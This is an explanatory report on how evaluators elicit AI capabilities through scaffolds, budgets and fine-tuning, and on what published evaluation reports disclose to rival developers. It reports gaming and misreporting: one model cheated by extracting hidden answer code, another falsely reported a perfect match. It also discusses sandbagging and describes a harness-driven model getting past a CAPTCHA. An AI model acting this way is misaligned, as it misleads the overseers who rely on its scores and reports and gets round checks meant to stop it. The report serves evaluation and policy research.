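# Elicitation methods in published AI capability evaluations: what developers can reuse

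## What capability evaluations are and why they need strong elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. AI companies, government institutes and a few independent organisations run these tests on new models, mostly for skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working for days without supervision. A model rarely performs at its best on the first try, so evaluators give it tools, build software around it, reword the instructions, let it try again, and sometimes train it further. This work is called elicitation. Evaluators often describe it when they publish the scores, and any developer who reads the description can use the same methods to make its own systems more capable.

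Developers may base major decisions on the results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees to take a specific action, such as pausing training or tightening security, if its systems cross a capability threshold. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases itself, to accomplish. An impressive skill is therefore not enough to cross a threshold. For example, a model that cleverly explains what a criminal group already knows adds little to the danger from that group.

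### One task, from prompt to score

A language model by itself takes in text and writes more text. It can't open a file or check whether its code runs. To let it act, evaluators wrap it in a program that carries out the commands it writes and feeds back the results. This program is the scaffold, often called a harness, and the model and scaffold together make an agent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes ReAct, one of the simplest scaffolds in use, as a loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous autonomous capabilities.

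A harmless example is a test of whether a model can repair software. Evaluators write a small program that calculates overdue library fines and plant a bug that makes the fines wrong for loans that run past the end of February in a leap year. In the prompt, they tell the model what the program is for, that some fines are wrong, and that it can run commands and edit files. The model answers with a command to list the files, and the scaffold runs it and pastes the output back. The model then opens the file with the date arithmetic, tries a few loans, notices that the code always gives February 28 days, rewrites the line and submits. A scoring script runs the repaired program on fifty loans that the model has never seen and counts the run as a success if all fifty fines are right.

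The model won't take the same path every time, so the evaluators run the task ten times, and it might succeed in seven. They repeat this for many tasks, some far harder, and write a report covering the model, tasks, setup, scores and conclusions.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, divides testing for dangerous skills into four steps. The developer first chooses a risk metric, such as how many hidden flaws a model slips into company code in a month. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the real thing or contains easier pieces of it. Next, it elicits the model's best performance on the proxy. Finally, it extrapolates from that performance to the risk, which is difficult. Developers need a proxy because they can't responsibly let a model attack a real hospital, for example, to see whether the attack works.

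### Four families of elicitation

Scaffolds and tools change what the model can see and do between steps. Without a command line, the model in the library example would have to find the bug just by reading the code.

Evaluators may prompt the model to break a problem into parts, or collect several answers and keep the best. These choices can greatly change the reported score. According to the forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research skill, then recalculated the same model's score to allow multiple attempts and got about 0.72.

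A larger inference budget lets a model use more text or computation before it has to stop. In a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

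Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further for a kind of task. It can improve a skill or remove the model's tendency to refuse certain requests, which would otherwise look like inability.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* leaves fine-tuning out of its list of techniques but still reports that research suggests elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. This largely explains why a developer would care about somebody else's scaffold, since training computation is expensive and a developer can read a description of a scaffold in an afternoon.

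### Why a failure proves so little

Suppose the evaluators in the library example forget to give the model a command line, and it fails all ten runs. A reader who sees only that result could conclude that the model can't fix bugs, even though it fixed this one in seven of ten runs with the better setup. Those seven successes show that the model has the capability, however often it fails with the worse setup. A failed run shows only that the model didn't succeed with the setup tested, since a prompt or tool that nobody tried might work.

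Under-elicitation means testing a model with methods so weak that the score understates what it can do. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and asks evaluators to present a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving when they have pushed as far as is feasible. It gives the example of GPT-5.5, which does better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold uses compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as the record grows. Testing the model without compaction would have understated its ability.

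Outsiders can't tell very well how large the shortfall usually is. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* judges reported capabilities to be substantially, "sometimes massively", weaker than the true ones. It also says that companies' elicitation is mostly hidden from outsiders, so the estimate is hard to check. A more specialised setup doesn't always help. When METR measured Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, neither agent outperformed METR's default scaffolds.

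Evaluators also need to check how a model succeeded before treating the success as proof of a capability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated on its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating runs were counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers neither figure robust.

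### What a person could get out of a model, and what the model might do by itself

Before releasing a model, a company making a safety decision wants to know that the model's capabilities don't exceed a certain level, which a lower bound can't establish. Redwood Research therefore defines elicitation more strictly than most people do, as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in deployment. It also distinguishes two purposes that the same techniques can serve.

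One purpose of elicitation is human-bounding, which means estimating the most a human adversary could get from the model by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or fine-tuning it. Evaluators use a red team to stand in for the attackers, and the estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists they represent and are probably more skilled. But no red team can stand in for all of machine learning research, and researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood therefore proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded when a later evaluation gives a worrying result.

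The other purpose, generalization-bounding elicitation, is to find out what the model might do by itself if something it meets in deployment unlocks behaviour that never appeared in the test. The main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Hiring a more skilled red team doesn't settle whether a model is sandbagging. A developer can fine-tune the model on similar tasks and argue that training would have removed any holding back, but a model trained on five of ten dangerous tasks may still be holding back on just one of the other five. Training on human demonstrations can also teach the model a worse strategy than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did, and a model that copied the humans might well have scored lower.

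Published elicitation methods mostly help bound what people could get a model to do. They are designed to be techniques that a capable outsider could use on a model, and outsiders can read about them and use them.

### What METR asked of evaluators in 2024, and what it asks now

METR's 2024 guidelines were an early attempt to specify how much effort an evaluator should make. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make all of that improvement first. Under the guidelines, the evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, adds the best available scaffold, and uses whichever version scores highest. The evaluator then practices on a development set, a group of tasks kept separate from the test set used for the final score.

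Most of the guidelines concern what to do when the model fails:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability. A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators should repair these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to reduce them on the development set and leave whatever remains in the final test.
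- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that may do damage elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but a model told to hurry will make mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators may either patch these in the final test or work on them beforehand and accept the rest.

At the end, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best score, write down why, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR had not yet run a full evaluation by these guidelines and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". METR's *Resources*, the collection that includes the guidelines, adds that the result can be too low or too high, depending on which failures the evaluators decide are spurious.

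METR still scrutinizes elicitation, but now does much of this by questioning the developer. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous skills to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and METR (2025) reviewed the method. Seven of METR's 17 recommendations concerned elicitation. METR asked for training data closer to the test, plots of performance against inference budget, a separate count of refusals, and a clear statement of the imagined attacker's resources. It considers its four urgent requests on elicitation met, although OpenAI supplied the plots for only one evaluation.

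For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A few months later, METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's claims about elicitation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own Codex harness, both under a nondisclosure agreement. Some knowledge of how to get the best performance from a model therefore passes between developer and evaluator without reaching the public.

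METR now also asks broader questions, which can't be answered by building a better scaffold. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to study incidents inside AI companies, whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

### The score and the method

A developer can learn from both an evaluation's result (the score signal) and the report's description of how the evaluators got it (method disclosure). The score signal shows which model or line of work looks promising, but the developer must still find the improvement, whereas method disclosure describes the improvement itself.

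In a hypothetical case, an institute tests a model on a full simulated break-in to a company network, and the model fails all 20 attempts. The institute also sets 50 easier exercises, each covering a small part of the break-in. The model solves 10 of them in a plain loop. It solves 20 after the evaluators build a scaffold in which the model keeps a running plan and a second copy of the model reviews each step before it is taken. The report's headline is reassuring because the model can't carry out the full attack, but two paragraphs later the report describes the scaffold that doubled the model's score on the exercises.

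A rival developer reading the report can't use the score of zero. The 20 out of 50 suggests that agents of this kind are worth some investment, but reaching that score took months of trial and error. The two paragraphs describe what to build, so the rival's engineers can try it on their own model that week, for ordinary programming as readily as for hacking. They can do this even though the tested model failed the dangerous task.

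A description of the scaffold is more useful to the rival when it comes with scores, because the jump from 10 to 20 shows that the scaffold is worth trying. The scores don't show whether it will help a different model, or whether the rival's engineers would have thought of it anyway, and how much the publication helped the rival depends a good deal on both.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss followed the same pattern. OpenAI reported that the default model stayed below its "High" capability thresholds in all three areas it tracks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that testing only the released version is flawed, because determined attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model, and describes the fine-tuning OpenAI did to find the model's ceiling. Readers had good reason to want that description, since a low score from unknown methods could just mean that nobody tried very hard.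 OpenAI now recommends that outside evaluators report their harness, budget and elicitation methods, subject to security and confidentiality, and AISI wants shared elicitation practices that reach the "broader capabilities communities" as well as safety researchers. The dispute over publishing arises because developers can copy the same details that make a low score believable.

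## What evaluation reports reveal about their methods

The two paragraphs in the last example saved the rival months of trial and error. Some real reports reveal less, and some reveal much more. We can compare them by the most useful thing they disclose. From least to most useful, the possibilities are the fact that some method worked, the method's name, a description of its parts, measurements of which parts helped, the prompts and tool definitions, the code, and the training data or trained weights.

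### What a competent team could rebuild

Suppose the institute had reported only that a change to the surrounding software doubled its model's score. A rival team couldn't rebuild the change from this, but it would learn that it could look for a similar gain without paying for a training run. It would still have to think of possible changes, build them and test them.

Naming a method helps readers only as far as they can look it up. "ReAct" leads to papers and free software, while a private name like "our version 3 agent" adds little to the bare fact that an agent was used. Even a public name can omit details that affect performance. In a March 2024 experiment, METR ran a public version of ReAct for comparison and had to add code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. Without these additions performance was "very poor", although neither has much to do with the idea behind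 ReAct. A name can be more useful if it includes the exact release. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), a paper about improving harnesses automatically, gives the exact releases of Claude Code and Codex used in its tests, so another team can install the same ones.

A rival developer that reads a description of the parts learns that it needs a running plan and a second copy of the model to review each step. It could have a rough version working within days. It would still have to write the reviewer's instructions, decide what happens when the reviewer rejects a step, and keep disagreements between the two copies from using up the budget. These are ordinary engineering problems, but the score may depend on how well the team solves them.

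Measurements of each part help a rival team decide what to leave out. If the plan alone raises the number of exercises the model solves from 10 to 19, and the reviewer adds only one more, the team can skip the reviewer and avoid running a second model to read every step. This requires evaluators to add the parts one at a time, which METR did only partly in its 2024 experiment. One upgrade combined new tools for reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision with reworded prompts and repairs that made the agent more robust, so a reader can't tell which of these changes mattered.

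Exact prompts and tool definitions (the text describing a model's tools and how to call them) remove most of the guesswork about wording. The team still has to write the program that carries out the calls and check that the wording suits its own model. Complete transcripts of an agent's runs are about as useful because they show what the model did at each step and where it went wrong, and a patient reader could work out much of the scaffold from them.

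Developers who reuse published code only have to install and adapt it, but that can take substantial work, and the result may perform poorly. METR modified a 2023 release of AutoGPT, an open-source agent, to run on its own systems. AutoGPT did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same underlying model.

Training data lets a team repeat the training on its own model if it has enough computing power and knows or can work out the procedure. Trained weights make that training unnecessary, but the improvement is limited to that one model, whereas a scaffold can be used with any model. A description alone can leave a team with a lot of work. At every step, METR's most elaborate agent of 2024 proposed eight actions, and a reward model (a model trained to rate actions) chose among them. METR trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings, and a team working from the description would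 have to collect roughly that many itself.

Some methods, though, can be fully described in one sentence. Any developer can copy the larger budget in AISI's hacking exercise by paying for more tokens, and can almost as easily copy the multiple attempts that Google DeepMind allowed on its AI research test. An evaluator who publishes the budget and the number of attempts has disclosed both methods in full, even if all the code is secret.

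### Methods that failed

A report may also describe methods that didn't work. Suppose the institute's evaluators spent two months on a scaffold in which five copies of the model vote on each step, and it did no better than the plain loop. Reporting this in one sentence could save the rival two months if it was planning to build the same scaffold.

In METR's 2024 experiment, AutoGPT and ReAct performed poorly, and some well-known research methods didn't fit the tasks at all. Reflexion, for instance, relies on an agent submitting an answer several times and getting feedback on each attempt, which METR's tasks did not allow. METR later found that Claude Code and Codex did not outperform its default scaffolds. Results like these might lead a small developer to take more care to test a specialised scaffold before replacing its plain loop with it.

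An account of how an agent fails can be even more useful, because it shows the reader what to fix. If evaluators write that their agent keeps forgetting which files it has read, most engineers will think of giving it a list of those files.

Developers shouldn't rely too heavily on reported failures. A method may have failed because the evaluators built it badly, or because their model was too weak to use it. An automated reviewer that couldn't spot mistakes in 2024 might spot them when run on a 2026 model, so a developer who rules out every method that once failed will probably miss some good ones.

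### Knowing that something can be done

Philosophers have terms for the difference between learning that something is possible and receiving the means to do it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm, and sorts these hazards by the form the information takes.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. He also says that a "mere demonstration" that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will succeed in copying it. Code, weights and exact prompts are data in this sense. Reporting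 only that a method worked is a demonstration, and naming the method or describing its parts conveys the idea in more or less detail.

Measurements often create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, the danger of pointing people to something that is already public. He reasons that an adversary must search countless options for the best one, so drawing attention to a few strong options shortens the search. A developer who wants a better agent has a similar problem. There are hundreds of papers about planning, memory and self-review to read, and the developer can use a table of what each technique added to a score to decide where to begin.

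Bostrom also describes a template hazard, which covers processes and organisational structures that a competitor might imitate. METR's 2024 guidelines are a process of this kind. Following the guidelines would improve a commercial coding agent just as well as a test of dangerous skills. (Bostrom's two remaining forms, which concern what a message reveals about its sender and how vivid wording affects a reader, matter little here.)

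An idea alone has already inspired at least one well-known agent, Auto-GPT. *Managing risks of our own work*, by ARC Evals (now METR), reports that Auto-GPT's creator said he was inspired by the description of ARC Evals' evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the safety document published with the model. ARC Evals thinks a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, was developed independently and before ARC Evals published its work.

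How much a developer gains from knowing that a method works depends on how much work remains. A country that knows a fission bomb is possible still needs fissile material and years of effort, while a company that knows a planning scaffold is possible needs a few engineers, perhaps only briefly. Software may also take over part of this work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports clear benefits from automatic harness improvement on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent gets no instructions and must work out the goal. If such tools work widely, knowing that a better harness exists will be enough for many developers, since they can leave a program running until it finds one. The evidence so far is narrow, since the test used 25 public games, picked because the researchers expected the benefits to show more clearly on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

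Bostrom lists ways in which information can do harm, but deliberately does not say how common or serious these harms are. His categories therefore help describe what a report reveals, but they can't show whether publishing it was a mistake.

### ARC Evals and METR in 2023 and 2024

ARC Evals had to decide how much to disclose in its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested whether agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. They gave four agents twelve tasks, from finding a file to fine-tuning a language model, and the agents completed only the easiest.

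Kinniment and colleagues describe the parts of their agents fairly fully. The simplest agent writes out its reasoning, runs commands, saves long outputs to a file and drops its earliest actions when the record grows too long. The others can also hand part of a task to a fresh copy of the model, exchange messages with it, or send it to browse the web. Kinniment and colleagues also explain in a few sentences, which need no code, how human overseers dealt with refusals. They do not claim the agents' design as a major technical contribution.

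ARC Evals did not publish the code, and it removed complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. Its best guess was that a fuller version would have reduced risk on balance, and it cited an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano for this view. But some people who reviewed the draft had significant concerns, so ARC Evals chose to be cautious. It also said it would share some of the unpublished material with AI labs and policymakers, so the redactions kept the details from the general public more than from the companies best able to use them.

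An outside programmer soon showed that the missing code mattered little for a simple agent. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes the programmer's agent, which was also based on GPT-4 and was similar to the simplest of ARC Evals' four agents, with a web browser added. The agent completed every task that any of those four had completed, and also created a Bitcoin wallet. It did worse on one task, setting up a language model on a rented server, where one of ARC Evals' agents had partly succeeded. The programmer reworded one task that the model refused and didn't attempt three of the hardest tasks.

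The reproduction may mean that the description was detailed enough to rebuild the agent from, or that nobody needed the description, since Kinniment and colleagues cite eight recent works that explore variants of the same architecture. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does suggest that the more elaborate features, such as handing work to fresh copies of the agent, weren't necessary for the tasks that the agents could do at all.

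In January 2024, Kinniment and colleagues published a fuller version under the name METR. It includes the agents' prompts, links to full transcripts, and examples of failures with ways to fix them. They describe the original as "more redacted" and still don't release the code. Within about half a year, they went from describing the parts to publishing the actual wording, along with much of the material about weaknesses that ARC Evals had first held back.

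In March 2024 METR also released code for the two simplest of the four scaffolds in its experiment. One lets a model run commands by writing them in a plain text format, and the other uses OpenAI's chat format with built-in tool calls. METR only briefly described the stronger two, with the extra tools and the reward model. METR's results suggest that readers didn't miss much, because the combined gain from all the scaffold improvements was too small to be statistically significant.

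In its guidelines of the same month, METR offers baseline agents but writes that it expects labs to have "significantly better agents". If METR was right, this code was most useful to newcomers and academic groups, and a frontier company would have learned more from the measurements.

### Booz Allen's attack harness

*The Offensive Frontier*, published in September 2026 by the American consulting and technology firm Booz Allen, reports large differences between models but gives developers almost nothing they can reuse. It introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, which averages two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for how far a model gets through an intrusion into a defended test network. The firm tested 18 models without any supporting software to measure what each could do by itself. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13.

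Booz Allen says that "Claude Sonnet" rivalled Mythos when paired with an attack harness. It describes the harness in general terms as software that gives a model tools, memory, feedback and a place to run its commands. It did not publish the harness's code or design, and it gives no score for Sonnet with the harness.

The missing score makes the claim hard to interpret. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* says the harness closed a 67-point gap, the difference between Mythos's 80 and Sonnet's 13. But that assumes the harness brought Sonnet to Mythos's level on the whole index. Sonnet 5 scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for intrusion, while Mythos scored 74 and 86. If the harness helped only with intrusion, which Booz Allen's discussion of harnesses emphasizes, it closed a 59-point gap on half of the index, and Sonnet may still have been far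 behind on the other half. Booz Allen also doesn't say how many runs the comparison is based on, or how Mythos would do with the same harness.

A rival learns from this that scaffolding can matter enormously for intrusion and may take little effort to build, because Booz Allen says "relatively simple supporting software" was enough to close the gap for less capable models. That is a strong reason to start building, but the rival would have to choose and test every component itself. In Bostrom's terms, this is a demonstration with hardly any data, and nobody outside the firm can check it.

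Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells cyber products. According to The Next Web, it published the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product built to disrupt autonomous attacks. Plenty of other evidence supports the general point that scaffolds raise performance, but readers have only the firm's word for the size of the harness effect. The Next Web also noticed an inconsistency in the report's findings on a real software flaw. Booz Allen writes that all nine frontier models tested on the flaw scored zero, but also that Anthropic's frontier models identified it.

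On its updated index page, as of October 28, 2026, Booz Allen ranks 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 first. It still tests them without scaffolding, and the page includes no results for any model with a harness.

### OpenAI and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's 2025 paper on gpt-oss-120b, discussed above, reveals more about method than most reports because the method was its subject. It describes the kind of fine-tuning that OpenAI considered a serious attempt to make the model dangerous. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned version, so anyone who wants to use it has to repeat the training.

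Some of the details that METR requested in its review are more useful for checking the result than for copying the method. A count of refusals, for example, helps readers judge whether OpenAI had reached the limit of the model's capabilities, but it hardly helps anyone build a stronger model. The budget plots help with both, since developers can judge from them how much extra computation is worthwhile.

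For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named compaction and explained that it shortens the record of earlier work. A team could use this description to add something similar to its own agent, but it would still have to decide when to shorten the record and how to recognise what the model will need later. The second task would probably take most of the effort. The public learned even less about GPT-5.6 Sol's harness, because the nondisclosure agreement covers the Codex guide that METR received.

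In June 2026, AISI announced that it was open-sourcing parts of the research stack behind its evaluations, building on Inspect, its evaluation toolkit. Such software can save another group months of work on running and scoring tests. But it doesn't necessarily include the agent that achieved AISI's best scores, since an evaluator can publish its testing software and keep its strongest agent private. AISI's budget result may be of more immediate use to a developer, because it shows what to change and how much the change can help.

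### The cases compared

The table places each case by the most detailed thing that readers received about its method.

| Case | What readers received | Work left for a competent team |
|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen, attack harness, 2026 | Bare fact, with a generic list of parts | Nearly everything, including finding out how large the gain is |
| OpenAI's Codex guide for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Bare fact that a guide exists | Everything in the guide |
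| OpenAI, compaction for GPT-5.5, 2026 | Name and purpose | Deciding when to shorten the record and what to keep |
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, 2026 | Exact releases of the harnesses used | Installing them, then running a search for improvements |
| Kinniment and colleagues, original version, 2023 | Description of the parts | Writing the prompts and code, which an outsider managed for a simple agent |
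| OpenAI, fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Description of the training, with a budget plot for one evaluation | Collecting data and repeating the training |
| AISI, hacking exercise, reported in 2026 | Measured gain from a larger budget | Paying for more tokens |
| Google DeepMind, AI research test | Measured gain from multiple attempts | Paying for more attempts |
| Kinniment and colleagues, January 2024 version | Prompts, full transcripts, failures and fixes | Writing the program around the prompts |
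| METR, two simplest scaffolds, March 2024 | Code | Adapting it to another model and system |
| METR, two strongest scaffolds, March 2024 | Short description and measured gains | Building the tools, collecting ratings and training a reward model |
| AISI, research stack, June 2026 | Code for parts of the stack | Adapting it, and building whatever the release leaves out |

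## Scaffolds and tools

Most of the cases in the table concern scaffolds. A developer who copies a scaffold wants to know whether it will help a different model. In some published comparisons, changing the scaffold matters more than changing the model, and in others it hardly matters. Knowing what a scaffold does at each step and which mistakes its parts prevent helps explain the difference.

### One step of a simple scaffold

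*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as whatever controls the model's input, how the software carries out the model's actions, and when the run ends. Let *s*ₜ be the state at step *t*, including the record of the run so far. The harness selects text from the state to show the model, *c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ), and the model responds with an action *a*ₜ. The harness runs the action and updates the state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). This repeats until a stopping rule, *T*, ends the run.

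Suppose the library from the earlier example now wants to let members pause a loan while on holiday, without paying fines for those days. Its software has grown to 400 files. The evaluators use the same plain loop as before. The model's context (the text it sees at a given step) starts with instructions, a description of the command line, and the library's request, and it grows with every command and its output.

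Between steps, the model retains only what is in its context. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a model never has direct access to the state, only to the part the harness shows it. If the scaffold cuts off the end of a long error message, even a very capable model can't read the missing lines. Much of the work of building a scaffold is making sure the right text reaches the model.

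### What each part repairs

A model with only a command line has to edit a file by retyping it or writing a search-and-replace command. In a 900-line file, it might omit a function or change the wrong line. A file-editing tool takes the old passage and its replacement, and returns an error if the old passage isn't in the file.

An editing tool can also cause failures. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five models in four configurable harnesses, and also tested Claude and GPT in their own vendors' harnesses. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Kimi K3 kept calling the editor without supplying the text to write. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, and it ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because of Kimi's malformed edits. Nearly all of them scored zero. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, an agent framework with separate tools for writing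 and editing files.

Another common failure is a command that never finishes. To test the holiday pause, the agent starts the library's website, and a web server keeps running until somebody stops it. A scaffold that waits for the command to end will use up the run's remaining time. A time limit fixes this by stopping the command and reporting the timeout to the model. Li and colleagues describe an image-editing task in which Kimi mistakenly left a program waiting for input in two harnesses. PI, a minimal harness with no default time limit, sent the model no message, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no result. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after five minutes, and the model worked out the cause and finished the task.

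Browsing helps when the model's knowledge is out of date. The library's code might use a calendar package that changed after the model's training, so the model calls a function that no longer exists. With a search tool or browser, it can read the current documentation. But each added tool needs a description that takes up context, and gives the model another chance to pick the wrong tool. The published results that Zhang and colleagues collected include a report from the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%.

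Memory keeps early decisions from getting lost. At step 20, the agent decides that a pause should move the due date and leave the fine calculation alone. By step 150, that decision may have dropped out of its context, and the agent might add a second correction to the fines. The agent is less likely to make this mistake if it records its decisions in a notes file that the scaffold regularly shows it.

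Compaction keeps an agent's context under its maximum size by replacing the oldest messages with a summary. The crudest alternative, deleting those messages, may remove the reason the agent rejected an approach it is about to try again. In one task that Li and colleagues examined, openJiuwen reduced 1,450 messages to three, and kept the location of the finished work, the measured scores, the rejected alternatives and the point at which to resume. That was the only one of Kimi's 63 tasks on that benchmark in which openJiuwen needed to compress anything, so compaction can be vital on very long tasks but make no difference on the rest.

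A second model that gives advice helps an agent that starts working before reasoning about the problem. In the library example, the agent might write a special rule for paused loans in each of the eleven places that calculate a fine. An advisor that reads the record before the next action could suggest changing the due date once instead. Triframe, one of METR's standard scaffolds, includes such an advisor. It also generates several possible actions and has copies of the model rate them.

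Asking a model to recheck its work helps less if it repeats the same faulty check. openJiuwen prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes. The prompt appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 tasks but didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues read closely. In one task, Kimi had to design a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared one frame of its output with a different frame of its own model, found no difference, and reported a perfect match. When prompted to recheck, it used the same comparison for seven more turns, and the grader found 123 wrong pixels.

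Sub-agents keep the bulky material from side tasks out of the main agent's context. For example, an agent may have to open 60 files to find every place where the code reads a due date, and their contents would crowd out everything else in its context. It can instead give the search to a fresh copy of the model, which reads the files and returns only a list of the eleven places. According to METR, Claude Code's main agent is a simple loop that can start sub-agents to search code or plan next steps. However, a sub-agent has only the information the main agent gives it, so it may miss something the main agent would have recognised as important.

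Some parts of a harness work by keeping the model going. When a reply reaches the maximum length, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue from its partial reasoning. Li and colleagues counted 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed this way, 48 of which scored above zero. In another case, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. In PI and another harness, the run ended there and scored zero. openJiuwen sent a different reminder, its standard message telling the model to continue, and the model found a way past the test and completed the task. The higher score on this task came from pushing the model past a point where a company might want its product to stop.

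### METR's experiment of 2024

Early evidence suggested that scaffolds added little to a model its developer had already trained to act as an agent. In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing a faulty server, building a small website, answering difficult science questions and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its performance had levelled off.

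With METR's simplest scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training, and OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded on 30%. METR's scaffold improvements, described above, raised this to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model's performance after competent fine-tuning for agency. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so its 5% score is probably too low and the estimated benefit of post-training too high. METR also left out several obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, so a better-equipped team might have gained more than eight points.

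The 2024 result is weak evidence about what scaffolds can do for current models, because models have changed a great deal since then. A scaffold has little to organise when an agent fails after ten steps, but it has more when an agent can work for hours and produces long records, runs slow commands and leaves jobs partly finished.

### Large differences on a public leaderboard

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. For most of its benchmarks, the leaderboard runs models in both a scaffold made for that benchmark and a general-purpose one. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed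 level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving equals roughly two years of progress.

They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. The benchmark and the cost of the run together accounted for about 52% of the variation in accuracy, measured on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Adding the scaffold's identity as a third predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity did.

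This finding needs some caution. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate the quality of a scaffold from the difficulty of the benchmark, although the method tries to do so. Holding cost constant may also understate the models' contribution, because stronger models tend to be more expensive. Nearly every comparison uses the same general scaffold as its baseline, in which the model must write Python code for every action. Gundlach and colleagues say that their results depend on this baseline, and that a baseline without tools would have made many of the other scaffolds look far better. They couldn't tell which parts of a scaffold produced the gains.

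Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-assistant work such as browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order mostly stayed the same.

### No advantage for Claude Code and Codex

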